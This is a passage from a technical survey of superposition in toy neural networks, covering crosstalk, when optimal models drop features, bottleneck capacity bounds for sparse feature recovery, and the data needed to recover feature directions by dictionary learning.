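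The limit comes from estimating each feature separately. The inputs fully determine the crosstalk ν_i, but it acts as noise on output i because that output has no information about which other features are active. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, avoids this limit by estimating all features jointly. It looks for the sparsest x that would produce the observed h, and with enough dimensions it can recover x exactly. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot match this optimal recovery. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) also attributes the shortfall to the encoder's simplicity, and leaves open which joint methods could handle tens of millions of features.

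Experiments also show a large gap between sparse autoencoders and algorithms that solve a separate optimisation problem for each input. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), such an algorithm recovers the features almost perfectly once the number of dimensions passes the compressed-sensing threshold, while sparse autoencoders stay at recovery scores of 0.2 to 0.5 however many dimensions there are. The encoder explains only part of this gap. When the per-input algorithm replaced the encoder but kept the autoencoder's learned feature directions, it still performed worse than a method that learned its own directions. In the toy model, training adjusts compression and expansion together, so errors from poorly learned directions don't arise.

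Cowsik and colleagues also ask how networks compute with features in superposition, since errors in the readouts would grow from layer to layer. They suggest that networks might avoid reading out single features, read them out over several layers, keep the computations simple, or correct errors along the way. They do not test these possibilities.

### Where other solutions do better

The Hadamard construction shows that the predicted loss is achievable, but not that nothing achieves less. At n = 2m, in fact, something does.

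Opposed pairs treat all features equally and reach the bound on σ, but their loss is only p²/6 per feature, or 0.00034 at p = 0.045. The reduced loss with bell-curve crosstalk is 0.0016, almost five times as much. Opposed pairs also have a lower loss than the decoder that is given the set of active features, whose loss is about p²/3 for rare features. This is possible because that decoder's loss is a lower bound only when crosstalk follows a bell curve. The crosstalk in opposed pairs has the same variance, but it consists of rare, large errors instead of constant small ones.

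Cowsik and colleagues' large networks apparently did not learn such arrangements, since their values of Λ were small and opposed pairs have Λ = 1. Training does move networks somewhat in that direction, since it makes large positive crosstalk rarer than a bell curve predicts. Guo and colleagues trained networks whose feature vectors were constrained to equal length, and found that this effect grows with m/n and vanishes as m/n goes to 0. When they replaced the bell curve with a crosstalk distribution built from the measured overlaps, the same formula matched the trained loss. The error therefore comes mainly from assuming a bell curve, not from treating crosstalk as independent noise.

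Equal treatment also fails in the narrow networks of Guo and colleagues, which drop some features. There is a sign of this in the table's last row. With ten features per dimension, storing 40 percent of the features and dropping the rest gives a loss of 0.0106 per feature, slightly below the 0.0107 from storing all of them equally. The p/3 regime still holds, because a dropped feature adds about as much loss as one overwhelmed by crosstalk.

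Correlated features are a more serious omission, because their crosstalk can carry information. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the ReLU autoencoder on records of which of 10,000 common words appear in each stretch of text. Words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", ended up with similar directions, so each helps to reconstruct the other. In the extreme case, where the features vary along at most m directions, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct them without error. The crosstalk on feature i, with means subtracted, is then (1 − |w_i|²)x_i, which is proportional to the signal.

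Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words at width 200. These weakened by width 800 but came back when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Filtering out crosstalk with a ReLU requires a vector of length about 1 for each of the n features, so the total squared length is about n. Projecting onto the m main directions of the data requires a total of only m, so the penalty favours projection. For data of this kind, ν_i is no longer independent of x_i, and a, b and σ do not determine the loss. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that a model in which each feature correlates with only a few others might still be simple enough to solve.

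## When does the best model leave some features out?

The symmetric solution gives every feature a vector of the same length. Guo and colleagues found that training produces this arrangement only if the bottleneck is wide enough. In narrower networks, some features get a vector and the rest get vectors of nearly zero length, even though all are equally frequent and equally important.

### What the trained networks do

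Guo and colleagues trained the standard model at many widths, with n = 10,000, K = 50 (so p = 0.005) and active values between 0 and 2. Feature vectors started at length 1 in random directions, and biases started at zero. Training ran for 30,000 steps, each on a fresh batch of 10,000 inputs, so a typical feature was active about 50 times per batch.

In narrow networks, the vector lengths form two tight clusters, one near zero and one near 1, and the biases split in the same way. In wide networks, the lengths form only one cluster. Guo and colleagues call these outcomes partial and full representation, and define the critical width m* as the smallest width at which the lengths form a single cluster. Their order parameter r/n, the fraction of features represented, rises steadily with the width, reaches 1 at m* and stays there. Networks trained from ten random starts gave almost identical values.

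A network with partial representation still uses superposition, because the number of represented features, r, exceeded the number of dimensions, m, at every width tested. This is expected, because adding a vector opposite to one of m orthogonal vectors lowers the loss when features are rare. The number of features per dimension, r/m, was highest near the transition between partial and full representation. The narrowest network in the data on full representation has m = 350 and about 29 features per dimension.

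### Two groups of features

To explain the split, Guo and colleagues assume that r features have equal biases and vectors of equal length, while the other n − r have no vector. They then calculate the loss of each group.

A dropped feature costs its variance, which for these values is

L_drop = (4/3)p − p²

The p² term is the reduction in loss from setting the bias to the feature's mean. Trained networks usually don't achieve this reduction, because a bias that has become negative keeps the output at zero and receives no gradient. At p = 0.005, the missed reduction is less than half a percent of the loss.

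For the represented features, the calculation is the one for the symmetric solution with r in place of n. Dropped features put nothing into the bottleneck, so only about rp active features create crosstalk. Guo and colleagues treat this crosstalk as a bell curve and assume that the vectors reach the Welch bound, so its variance is

σ² = rp × (4/3) × (r − m)/(m(r − 1)) ≈ (4/3)p(r/m − 1)

Choosing the best length and bias for this σ gives the loss L_rep of a represented feature. (Their full calculation also averages over the number of represented features that happen to be active, which varies from input to input. The formula above uses the mean.) The loss per feature is then

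L(r) = (r/n) L_rep + (1 − r/n) L_drop

The last step is to find the r between m and n that minimises L(r). Dropping a feature adds its variance to the loss but removes its crosstalk with all the others. The calculated r and loss closely match those of the trained networks as the width changes.

### Where the critical width comes from

When features are very rare and the crosstalk is weak, the loss of a represented feature is approximately

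L_rep ≈ (2/3)p²(r/m) log(1/p)

Suppose the network represents everything, so r = n. Dividing by the cost of dropping a feature, which is close to (4/3)p, gives

L_rep / L_drop ≈ K log(n/K) / (2m)

Crosstalk grows with K and shrinks as the width m increases, while the loss from dropping a feature does not depend on m. Representing features therefore becomes worthwhile once m reaches a value proportional to K log(n/K).

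Setting the ratio to 1 gives half of K log(n/K), but that only compares representing every feature with representing none. The last feature to join brings its own error and also adds crosstalk to every other feature, and in this approximation the two costs are equal. Writing M for K log(n/K), the total loss is

L ≈ (4/3)p × [1 − r/n + (r/n)² M/(2m)]

The minimum is at r/n = m/M, until r reaches n at

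m* ≈ K log(n/K)

For n = 10,000 and K = 50, the formula gives 50 × log 200 ≈ 265. The narrowest network in the data that represented every feature had m = 350, so the formula is too low by up to a quarter. Most of the gap comes from assuming weak crosstalk. Minimising L(r) numerically, with the number of active features held at its mean, gives a critical width of about 340. At that width the standard deviation of the crosstalk is 0.43 and the best threshold is about 1.1, which is above the average active value. The limiting formula assumes that the ReLU hardly affects active features, but here it sets about half of them to zero.

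There is better evidence for the form of the expression than for its constant. When Guo and colleagues varied K and divided each width by K log(n/K), the transitions lined up. The constant is 1 only for values between 0 and 2. For active values with mean v̄ and variance s², the limiting formula becomes

m* ≈ [4s²/(v̄² + s²)] K log(n/K)

so a wider spread of values should raise the critical width. In trained networks with K = 16 it lowered the critical width. Numerical minimisation gets the direction right, so the fault lies in the limiting formula and not in the picture of two groups.

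Shi and colleagues, writing in the same month, described the phase boundaries of the ReLU model as measured and those of the quadratic network as exact. The new theory gives a calculated boundary, but it assumes the form of the solution and the bell curve, and it does not prove that no other arrangement is better. The expression K log(n/K) also appears in theorems on recovering sparse inputs. Sarkar and Deka (2026) had already taken it from those theorems as a critical width in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*.

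### Why identical features get different treatment

In the theory of capacity, representing some features and leaving out others makes sense if returns to capacity first increase and then diminish. Guo and colleagues' approximation has this property. If the r represented vectors form a tight frame in m dimensions, each has capacity m/r. When a feature has very little capacity, crosstalk is so strong that representing the feature reduces the loss by almost nothing. When it has a lot, it is already accurate, so more capacity adds little. For p = 0.005, the reduction in loss per unit of capacity is greatest at about 29 features per dimension.

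If a network has fewer than 10,000/29 dimensions, an equal split would give every feature less than this amount. It is better to give 1/29 of a dimension to as many features as possible and drop the rest. The table shows the calculated losses, as a percentage of the loss from dropping all features:

| Width m | Features represented | Loss | Loss if all features share equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,900 | 86% | 95% |
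| 200 | 5,900 | 72% | 77% |
| 340 | 10,000 | 53% | 53% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 36% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 16% | 16% |

In this simplified calculation, the best number of features per dimension depends only on p, so r grows in proportion to m until no features are left to add. This agrees with an early observation by Elhage and colleagues. In their networks with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features learned, and the total number of features did not affect this as long as it was much larger than the width.

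In the larger experiments, r/m rises towards the transition, so the proportionality is only approximate. This is probably because very narrow networks represent few active features at a time. At m = 35, the calculation gives only about five per input, and this number fluctuates too much for a single noise level to describe the crosstalk well.

### Why the transition is continuous

Each feature is either represented or left out, and its vector length jumps between roughly 0 and 1. As the network gets wider, it represents a few more features at a time, so the fraction of features represented rises gradually.

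The loss has no corner at m* either, unlike in the model with two features and one dimension. Just below m*, the network represents nearly all features, so extra width reduces the loss at the same rate as just above it. In the limiting formula, the loss as a fraction of the loss from dropping every feature is 1 − m/(2M) below the transition and M/(2m) above it. At m = M, both expressions equal 1/2 and have slope −1/(2M), and only the curvature changes.

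In physical systems, fluctuations usually grow near a continuous transition. Guo and colleagues looked for this growth by comparing networks trained from different random starts. The spread in r/n increased only mildly below m*, and the relative spread in the loss had no peak. They did not locate the critical point precisely, so the evidence that the transition is continuous comes from the smooth rise of r/n rather than from fluctuations.

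### The loss on either side

Far below m*, dropped features account for most of the loss, so

L ≈ (4/3)K/n

This is proportional to K and doesn't depend on m. Closer to the transition, the width matters somewhat more. In the table, going from 100 to 200 dimensions lowers the loss by 16 percent.

Well above m*, crosstalk accounts for all of the loss, as in the symmetric solution:

L ≈ (2/3)(K²/(nm)) log(n/K)

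Doubling the width now halves the loss, and doubling K from 50 to 100 multiplies the loss by about 3.5. This factor is slightly less than four because the logarithm shrinks. Guo and colleagues measured the loss as a function of K at one width on each side of the transition and found the predicted near-linear and near-quadratic growth.

The number of active features can also vary more than it does when features are independent. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of this by drawing the number from a broader distribution and then choosing that many features at random. The critical width rose. The loss also rose in fully representing networks, because inputs with many active features have disproportionately more crosstalk, but it barely changed in partially representing ones. The critical width cannot keep rising indefinitely, because if all features were always active together, a single vector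 could record whether they were on, and a network of width 1 could reconstruct every input if the active values were also fixed.

### Unequal firing probabilities

Real features are unlikely to be equally frequent. Guo and colleagues made p_i proportional to i^(−ε) while keeping K fixed. A larger ε makes the frequencies more unequal. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.2, the most frequent feature is active about five times as often as the average, and the rarest about 0.8 times as often.

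Narrow networks mostly represent the frequent features and drop the rare ones. As the width grows, the best model adds features roughly in order of frequency. The critical width is larger than when all features are equally frequent, because the last features added are the rarest. Representing a rare feature reduces the loss less, but its output still picks up crosstalk on all the inputs where the feature is inactive.

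The approximation reproduces this rise in m* if the represented group consists of the r most frequent features. It does not explain why the loss fell as ε rose in trained networks that represent every feature. It gives all represented features the same noise level, and in the large-system limit its loss then depends only on the average firing probability.

Part of the explanation is that frequent features get more leverage, and so less crosstalk, once each feature can have its own noise level. For small differences in frequency, Guo and colleagues find

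L ≈ L_equal − c × sum over i of (p_i − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average firing probability and c is positive. With less crosstalk, a frequent feature needs less filtering, so its vector is slightly shorter and its bias less negative. Trained networks with K = 10 changed in all these directions, but by less than predicted. The expansion requires ε log n to be much smaller than 1, and in this experiment it was 1.8.

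The correction also assumes that a feature overlaps equally with frequent and rare features. But *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) had found that, in the same kind of network, frequent features had small and nearly equal overlaps with one another, while rare ones overlapped more. This arrangement protects the features that matter most to the loss from the most common sources of crosstalk.

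When feature frequencies are very unequal, the two phases are no longer distinct. In networks with K = 1 and ε = 2, vector lengths decreased continuously from frequent to rare features even at small widths, with no gap between represented and dropped features. Guo and colleagues found that the distinction disappears above an exponent of about 1, roughly the value Liu and colleagues measured for the frequencies of words and word pieces in text.

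### Limits of the symmetric solution

Cowsik and colleagues attributed the uneven diagonal entries at n = 128 to the networks' small size, and reported that equal treatment emerges at every p and m/n as n grows. But in the standard model these entries are the squared lengths of the feature vectors, so a split into represented and dropped features would produce the same kind of variation.

A split of this kind should persist in larger networks. In the calculation above, the boundary for each p lies at a fixed value of m/n, however large n is. At p = 0.005, that value is about 3.4 percent. The symmetric solution is the best of the arrangements considered only when m/n is above the boundary.

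The two sets of experiments may disagree because the advantage of dropping features is often small. With p = 0.045 and ten features per dimension, dropping features lowers the calculated loss by about 1 percent, which would be hard to see when comparing loss curves. The advantage is larger at p = 0.005 and m = 100, where storing all features equally raises the loss by 11 percent.

### Could training produce the split by itself?

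Weight decay can also make a network drop features. Liu and colleagues used it to control how many features their networks represented. Networks trained with strong weight decay represented mostly the frequent features, while those trained with a reversed penalty that pushed every vector towards length 1 represented nearly all features. Guo and colleagues trained without weight decay, so it can't be the cause of their partial phase.

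Stopping training too early can also give misleading results. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension and superposition had no benefit. After 1,500 steps, about 8 percent of features still appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05, and 82 percent at p = 0.01. After 8,000 steps none did, and the loss was close to zero. Rare features appear in few training inputs, so their vectors take longer to move apart. A phase diagram that uses the same number of training steps at every point can therefore show a boundary caused only by the training time.

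This problem is unlikely to explain the partial phase. Guo and colleagues started every vector at length 1, so the network had to shrink thousands of vectors to reach the partial phase, and an unfinished run would look like full representation. The loss had also levelled off before the end of training, and extending runs to 50,000 steps changed nothing.

The choice of measurement can also create an apparent phase. Bal also trained networks with 160 features in 20 dimensions at p = 0.01 and found a capacity of about 0.08 for every feature, so the automatic classification counted them all as dropped. But their average squared length was 1.40, which means the network was representing all of them. Bal describes this as a possible third regime, called diffuse sharing. However, the capacity formula used there omits one factor of the squared length. Restoring it gives a capacity of about 0.11, close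 to the 0.125 that an equal division of 20 dimensions would allow. The critical width also suggests full representation, since K log(n/K) is only about 7 for this network, although K = 1.6 is too small for the theory to be reliable.

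## How many features can a bottleneck hold?

At the critical width K log(n/K), a model minimises squared error by storing every feature. This objective allows small false outputs. A stricter criterion requires nonzero outputs for exactly the active features, either for nearly all inputs or for every input. Under this criterion, a bottleneck can handle far fewer active features, and the number also depends on the decoder.

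Shi and colleagues separate seven quantities that papers on superposition call capacity. The first three, the ratio n/m, the feature capacities C_i and the Welch bound, describe only the feature vectors. The fourth and fifth are the widths at which a decoder can recover K active features, one for a linear readout and one for sparse optimisation, the joint estimation used in compressed sensing. The sixth is the number of messages that m numbers of limited precision can distinguish, and the seventh is the number of functions a network can compute from stored features.

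Counting messages gives a very loose limit. If each of 1,000 dimensions can take 16 distinguishable values, the bottleneck carries 4,000 bits, enough to specify any set of up to about 430 active features out of 100,000. With unlimited precision there is no limit at all. Li and colleagues describe a code that needs only 2K numbers, however large n is. Number the features from 1 to n, and store the coefficients of the polynomial

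P(y) = product over active features l of (y − l)²

P(i) is zero if feature i is active and at least 1 otherwise. It is also linear in the coefficients, so a linear readout with a threshold identifies every active feature. But with n = 100,000 and K = 16, the coefficients can reach about 10^160, so the slightest rounding would ruin the readout. The toy model can't use such a code anyway, because its encoder is linear.

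### Recovery for nearly all inputs

Suppose that features are either 0 or 1, that each is active independently with probability p, and that all feature vectors have length 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues set the bias to −1/2 minus the mean crosstalk. Before the ReLU, output i is then

(x_i − 1/2) + sum over j ≠ i of (w_i·w_j)(x_j − p)

The first term is 1/2 for an active feature and −1/2 for an inactive one. The output is therefore nonzero exactly when it should be, as long as the second term stays below 1/2 in size. Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability that this fails for one output, and adding up the bounds for all n outputs limits the probability of any failure. For a tight frame whose largest overlap is μ in absolute value, every output is right with probability at least 1 − ε if

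K ≤ m × [1/(8 log(2n/ε)) − μ/6]

If μ is much smaller than 1/log n, K can be of order m/log n.

This result holds for a given W and random inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, instead fixes the set of active features and draws the feature vectors at random. The active values can be anything between −1 and 1, provided they don't depend on W. With probability at least 1 − ε, the readouts w_i·h are all within t of the correct values if

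m ≥ (2K/t²) log(2n/ε)

At t = 1/2, this is the previous condition without the μ term. If the bottleneck is noisy, part of the tolerance t must cover the noise, and the noise the guarantee allows per dimension shrinks like 1/√(log n). Vompa ran 40,000 trials at each of many sizes, with m between 64 and 512, and found that a bell-curve estimate of the failure probability became accurate as failures became rare.

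Both results are sufficient conditions, so recovery may still work beyond them. Li and colleagues find where it actually breaks down for random feature vectors, using their exact distribution of the readouts. The crosstalk has standard deviation σ ≈ √(K/m). Among n − K inactive readouts, the largest is about σ√(2 log(n − K)). The smallest of the K active ones is about 1 − σ√(2 log K). A threshold can separate the two groups if the first number is below the second, which requires

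m > K × [√(2 log K) + √(2 log(n − K))]²

In the large-system limit, recovery almost certainly succeeds if the width is any fixed percentage above this value, and almost certainly fails if it is any fixed percentage below. If n is enormous compared with K, the value is about 2K log n. A threshold fixed at 1/2 would need four times that width. Because inactive outputs far outnumber active ones, the best threshold moves close to 1, which gives the inactive outputs nearly twice as much room for crosstalk as a threshold of 1/2.

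### Recovery for every input

The worst input for an inactive feature i has the K features with the largest positive overlaps active. The bias must be negative enough to keep output i at zero on this input. If feature i is active, the worst companions are the K − 1 features with the most negative overlaps, and the output must still be positive. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a bias meeting both demands exists exactly when

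(sum of the K largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the sizes of the K − 1 most negative overlaps) < |w_i|²

If this holds for every i, the model identifies every set of up to K active features. If it fails for any i, no choice of biases works. The condition is easy to check for a given matrix, unlike its counterpart in compressed sensing.

In an equiangular tight frame, all vectors have length 1 and all overlaps have the same size, which is

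μ = √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

Suppose some feature has at least K positive and K − 1 negative overlaps. The condition for that feature is then (2K − 1)μ < 1. Could an equiangular tight frame avoid this by giving every feature overlaps of mostly one sign? Flipping some of the vectors can make all overlaps of one chosen feature positive, and every other feature then has the same, known number of negative overlaps. Two features with very unbalanced signs would contradict that number, so at most one feature can be very unbalanced. For n > m + 1, the largest K that works for every input is therefore exactly

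half of 1/μ rounded up to a whole number, itself rounded down

The guarantee is about √m/2 when n is much larger than m. For random vectors, it is weaker by a factor of order √(log n).

Using a separate decoding matrix doesn't much change how many features a bottleneck can hold. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how wide a bottleneck must be for some encoder and some linear readout to recover every input with K active values between −1 and 1, to within a fixed tolerance t. They prove that a width of order K² log n is sufficient and one of order (K²/log K) log(n/K) is necessary.

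For the first part, Garg and colleagues use random vectors with entries ±1/√m. At this width, all overlaps are likely to be below t/K, so K active features can't add up to an error of t. The second part has to cover every pair of matrices. The n × n matrix of readouts has rank at most m and diagonal entries close to 1. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that such a matrix has a large off-diagonal entry if m is too small. They apply the theorem to every sufficiently large subset of features, so each such subset contains a pair that interferes. By a theorem of Pál Turán on graphs, some feature then receives interference from at least 2K others. For at least K of these, the interference has the same sign, so activating them together produces an error larger than t.

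The same lower bound holds if the task is only to classify each feature as active or inactive, so adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't help much. Sparse optimisation avoids the K² factor, which comes from reading each feature separately, and needs a width of order only K log(n/K) to recover every input exactly.

With separate matrices for the feature and readout vectors, the feature vectors can overlap strongly. Garg and colleagues add one long vector to all the feature vectors and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the readout vectors. The feature vectors then point in almost the same direction, but a width of order K² log n still suffices because crosstalk comes only from the overlap between one feature's readout vector and another's feature vector.

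### 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 features

The table applies these results to m = 1,000 and n = 100,000. "Nearly all inputs" means a probability of 99 percent, and the tolerance is 1/2.

| Criterion | Feature vectors | Active features K |
|---|---|---|
| m/log n, with no constants | – | 87 |
| Nearly all inputs, bound of Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Equiangular | 2 |
| Nearly all inputs, bound of Vompa | Random | 7 |
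| Nearly all inputs, exact distribution of Li and colleagues | Random | 12 |
| Large-system threshold of Li and colleagues | Random | 19 |
| Every input, formula of Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Equiangular | 16 |
| Every input, bound of Garg and colleagues | Random | 2 |

The figure of 87 is not a prediction, because "of order m/log n" describes how K grows with the width but omits a constant, which matters most here. If 87 features were active in a bottleneck with random feature vectors, the crosstalk would have a standard deviation of 0.29. Even a threshold of 1, which misses about half of the active features, would let about 35 inactive ones through.

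Most of the drop from 87 to 2 comes from the factor of 8, which reflects the margin of 1/2 and leaves 11. Requiring 99 percent confidence replaces log n with log(2n/ε) and leaves 7.4. The μ term then subtracts 5.2, even though μ = 0.031 is the smallest value the Welch bound allows. With random vectors of this size, the largest overlap is about 0.2, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For random vectors, its bound becomes positive only when the width reaches around 20,000.

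But 2 is also much too low. An equiangular tight frame that handles every input with up to 16 active features also handles nearly all random inputs that average 8, because these rarely have more than 16. The worst-case theorem thus gives a better guarantee for typical inputs than the typical-case theorem. With 100 features per dimension, the typical-case bound overtakes the worst-case formula only at about 10,000 dimensions, although comparing m/log n with √m would suggest that it was already ahead at 1,000.

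The figure of 16 requires an equiangular tight frame of exactly this size, and none exists. Unless n is m + 1 or 2m, an equiangular tight frame with more vectors than dimensions can exist only if 1/μ is an odd whole number, and here it is 31.8. The Welch bound implies that no set of 100,000 unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions can guarantee recovery for more than 32 active features, and a rough estimate for random vectors gives only 3.

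Even the large-system threshold is only approximate at this size. With K = 19 active features, the best fixed threshold gets every output right on only about 80 percent of inputs. To reach 99 percent, K has to fall to 12. By comparison, Li and colleagues cite a result that sparse optimisation recovers typical nonnegative inputs at a width of about 2K log(n/K), which would allow about 70 active features here.

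### Why the number of features can be exponential

All these conditions can be solved for n instead of K. At a tolerance of 1/2, Vompa's bound becomes

n = (ε/2) e^(m/(8K))

For 1,000 dimensions and 99 percent confidence, this allows 360 million features if 5 are active, 280,000 if 7 are active and 1,300 if 10 are active. With 10 active features, doubling the number of dimensions to 2,000 raises the limit to 360 million.

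The growth is exponential because an inactive feature puts nothing into the bottleneck. Adding one leaves the crosstalk on all other outputs unchanged and only creates one more output that could be wrong. That output is wrong with probability at most 2e^(−m/(8K)), so the model can have exponentially many such outputs before an error becomes likely. With the best threshold, the number of features can grow roughly as e^(m/(2K)) when n is very large compared with K.

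When the result must hold for every input, the exponent is proportional to m/K² instead of m/K. In 1,000 dimensions, Garg and colleagues' construction allows about 600,000 features if 2 are active at once. If 3 are active, it allows only about 100, fewer than the 1,000 that would fit if each feature had its own dimension.

Equiangular tight frames can't have exponentially many vectors, since at most m(m + 1)/2 lines in m dimensions can be equiangular. This bound is also why the frames' limit of order √m doesn't contradict the lower bound of Garg and colleagues. When n is at most about m² and K is of order √m, log(n/K) and log K differ only by a constant factor.

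Exponential growth also requires K to stay fixed as features are added, so each feature has to become rarer. If each feature keeps its probability p, K = np grows with n, and the number of features is roughly proportional to the width. At p = 0.001, the same bound allows about 8,700 features in 1,000 dimensions and 16,600 in 2,000.

### Computing with stored features

A network usually has to combine features as well as store them. Li and colleagues study a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of features directly from h. The unit for features i and j adds their readouts, w_i·h + w_j·h, and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. Without crosstalk, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so 3/2 is a natural threshold.

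They compare two standards of success. One requires every unit to be correct with probability approaching 1, and the other requires the expected number of wrong units to approach zero. For random feature vectors and log n much larger than log K, the required widths are:

| Standard | Threshold 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit correct with high probability | 8K log n | 2K log n |
| Expected number of wrong units near zero | 16K log n | 4K log n |

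The second standard is harder to meet, even though a single wrong unit already violates the first, because units share readouts, so many can fail at once. With the threshold at 3/2, a pair with one active feature fails when its two crosstalk terms add up to more than 1/2. At a width of 16K log n, a given active feature has crosstalk above 1/4 with a probability of roughly 1/√n. On such an input, roughly √n inactive features also have crosstalk above 1/4, and each forms a failing pair with the active one. The expected number of wrong units is therefore of order K, even though nearly every input produces no errors.

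The gap can be extreme. In one simulation with K = 1,024 and n = K^64, the width was 50 percent above the transition for the first standard. The simulation drew only the most extreme readouts, without building W. All 4,096 sampled inputs gave completely correct outputs, but the calculated expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10^19 per input. An average error measured on a sample can therefore miss nearly all of the true average.

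For recovering single features, both standards lead to the same threshold, because no two outputs share a readout. Recovery is also easier than AND when K is not negligible. The smallest sum for a pair of active features contains two low active readouts. It must exceed the largest sum for a mixed pair, which contains one high active and one high inactive readout. The required width is

K × [3√(2 log K) + √(2 log(n − K))]²

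With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 features, this formula allows 8 active features, compared with 19 for recovery. At n = K⁴, computing AND directly needs a width of 50K log K, whereas a network that first recovers the features and then combines them needs only 18K log K. The difference disappears when n is far larger, because the inactive readouts then dominate both formulas.

These transitions are not very sharp at practical sizes. At K = 1,024 and n = K⁴, computing AND with 99 percent success requires about 1.5 times the width at the centre of the transition, where success is only about 15 percent. For inputs chosen to cause errors, the required width is of order K² log n, as it is for recovery.

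### Power activation functions

With the activation function t^q, where q is an odd whole number, capacity is a matter of average error again. The recovered signal, meaning the reduction in squared error compared with always outputting zero, is of order pm without superposition. With superposition, for q of at least 3, large m and n above m^q, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that it is

- at least a constant times the smaller of pm^q and mp^(1/q);
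- at most a constant times pm^q;
- at most a constant times m, if the active values have a distribution similar enough to a bell curve.

The constants depend only on q and the distribution of the values. The first two bounds match when p is below m^(−q).

The upper bound of pm^q comes from rewriting the output. The power of an inner product is itself an inner product of longer vectors:

(w_i·h)^q = (w_i ⊗ … ⊗ w_i)·(h ⊗ … ⊗ h)

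Each tensor product on the right has q factors, so its m^q entries are all the products of q coordinates. For q = 2 and m = 2, the entries are h_1², h_1h_2, h_2h_1 and h_2². The nonlinear output is therefore a linear readout of m^q numbers, and using the best possible coefficients can only increase the recovered signal. These numbers vary along at most m^q uncorrelated directions. Each direction can explain at most an amount proportional to p, because any unit-length combination of the features has a variance proportional to p. The total recovered signal is therefore at most of order pm^q.

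To approach this limit, a model must store about m^q features whose crosstalk stays small after the activation function. The activation function raises each readout to the power q, which leaves a readout of 1 unchanged but shrinks an overlap g to g^q. The finite-field construction provides m^q unit vectors whose overlaps are at most a constant times 1/√m. When one feature is active, the squared error on each other output is of order m^(−q), so the total over m^q outputs is of order 1, comparable with the signal. Scaling W keeps this error below the benefit. Random vectors fall slightly short because their largest overlaps are bigger by a factor of about √(log m).

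The condition p < m^(−q) is very restrictive, because it means that fewer than one of the m^q stored features is active on average. At m = 1,000 and q = 3, the model could store about a billion features, but only if each were active on fewer than one in a billion inputs.

For larger p, the proof of the lower bound limits crosstalk by storing fewer features, about mp^(1/q − 1). At m = 1,000, q = 3 and p = 10^(−6), this is 10 million features, of which 10 are active on average. Ignoring constants, the recovered signal is between 10 and 1,000, compared with 0.001 without superposition. The ratio between the bounds is largest at this p.

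The upper limit of order m holds for any activation function, and even for a decoder that is told which features are active. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner suspect that the upper bound, not the lower one, is too loose. In numerical optimisation with 6,000 features, q = 3, and widths of 10 and 15, the recovered signal was proportional to p when features were very rare, as predicted. At larger p, the results did not show which bound is closer to the truth.

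## How much data does it take to recover the feature directions?

The capacity results assume that the feature vectors are known. Someone who studies a trained network doesn't have them and sees only the vectors h in the bottleneck. Suppose we record N of these and write them side by side as the columns of a matrix Y with m rows. Then

Y = WX + noise

where each column of X holds the n feature values of one sample, most of them zero. The task is to recover both W and X from Y alone. This is dictionary learning, with W as the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder attempts the same thing: the columns of its decoder estimate the feature vectors, and its hidden activations estimate X. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the problem as conceptually harder than recovering sparse inputs through a known matrix.

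However large N is, the feature directions can be recovered only up to order and, if active values can have either sign, up to sign. Reordering the columns of W and the rows of X in the same way leaves Y unchanged, and so does flipping the sign of a feature vector and of all its activations.

### Counting measurements and unknowns

The problem depends on three ratios: features per dimension n/m, samples per dimension N/m, and the density p of active features. The physics papers hold all three fixed while n, m and N grow, so K = pn grows in proportion to m. They use N, M and P for the numbers of features, dimensions and samples, and measure data in samples per feature, which is N/n in our notation.

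Without noise, Y supplies mN numbers. The unknowns are the nm entries of W and the values of about KN nonzero entries of X. Exact recovery needs at least as many measurements as unknowns, so

n/N + K/m ≤ 1, or N ≥ nm/(m − K)

The positions of the nonzero entries don't affect the bound, because specifying them takes a finite amount of information, while an exact real number holds an unlimited amount. With 1,000 features, 500 dimensions and 200 active features, the bound is 1,667 samples, or 1.67 per feature and 3.3 per dimension.

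For a long time, the proved guarantees required far more samples than this. An early theorem, cited in *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2012), ensures a unique answer if N exceeds K + 1 times the number of ways to choose K features out of n. For 100 features with 5 active, that is about 450 million samples, whereas the counting bound in 50 dimensions is 111. *Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2013) reports that later proofs reduced the requirement to order n log n in some settings.

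### The replica calculation

To find out what typical data determine, Krzakala and colleagues draw W and X at random. Every entry of W is normal with variance 1/n, and every entry of X is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise standard normal. The learner knows these distributions, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of any candidate pair:

P(W, X | Y) = P(W) P(X) P(Y | WX) / Z(Y)

Averaging the candidates with these weights gives the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Z(Y) is the total weight of all candidates, and −log Z(Y) is the free energy. Its average over random data determines the error, but averages of logarithms are hard to compute. The full derivation, in Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2014), *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*, goes as follows:

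1. Replace the logarithm by a power, using the fact that log Z is the limit of (Z^r − 1)/r as r goes to 0. For a whole number r, Z^r is the total weight of r copies of (W, X), all fitted to the same Y.
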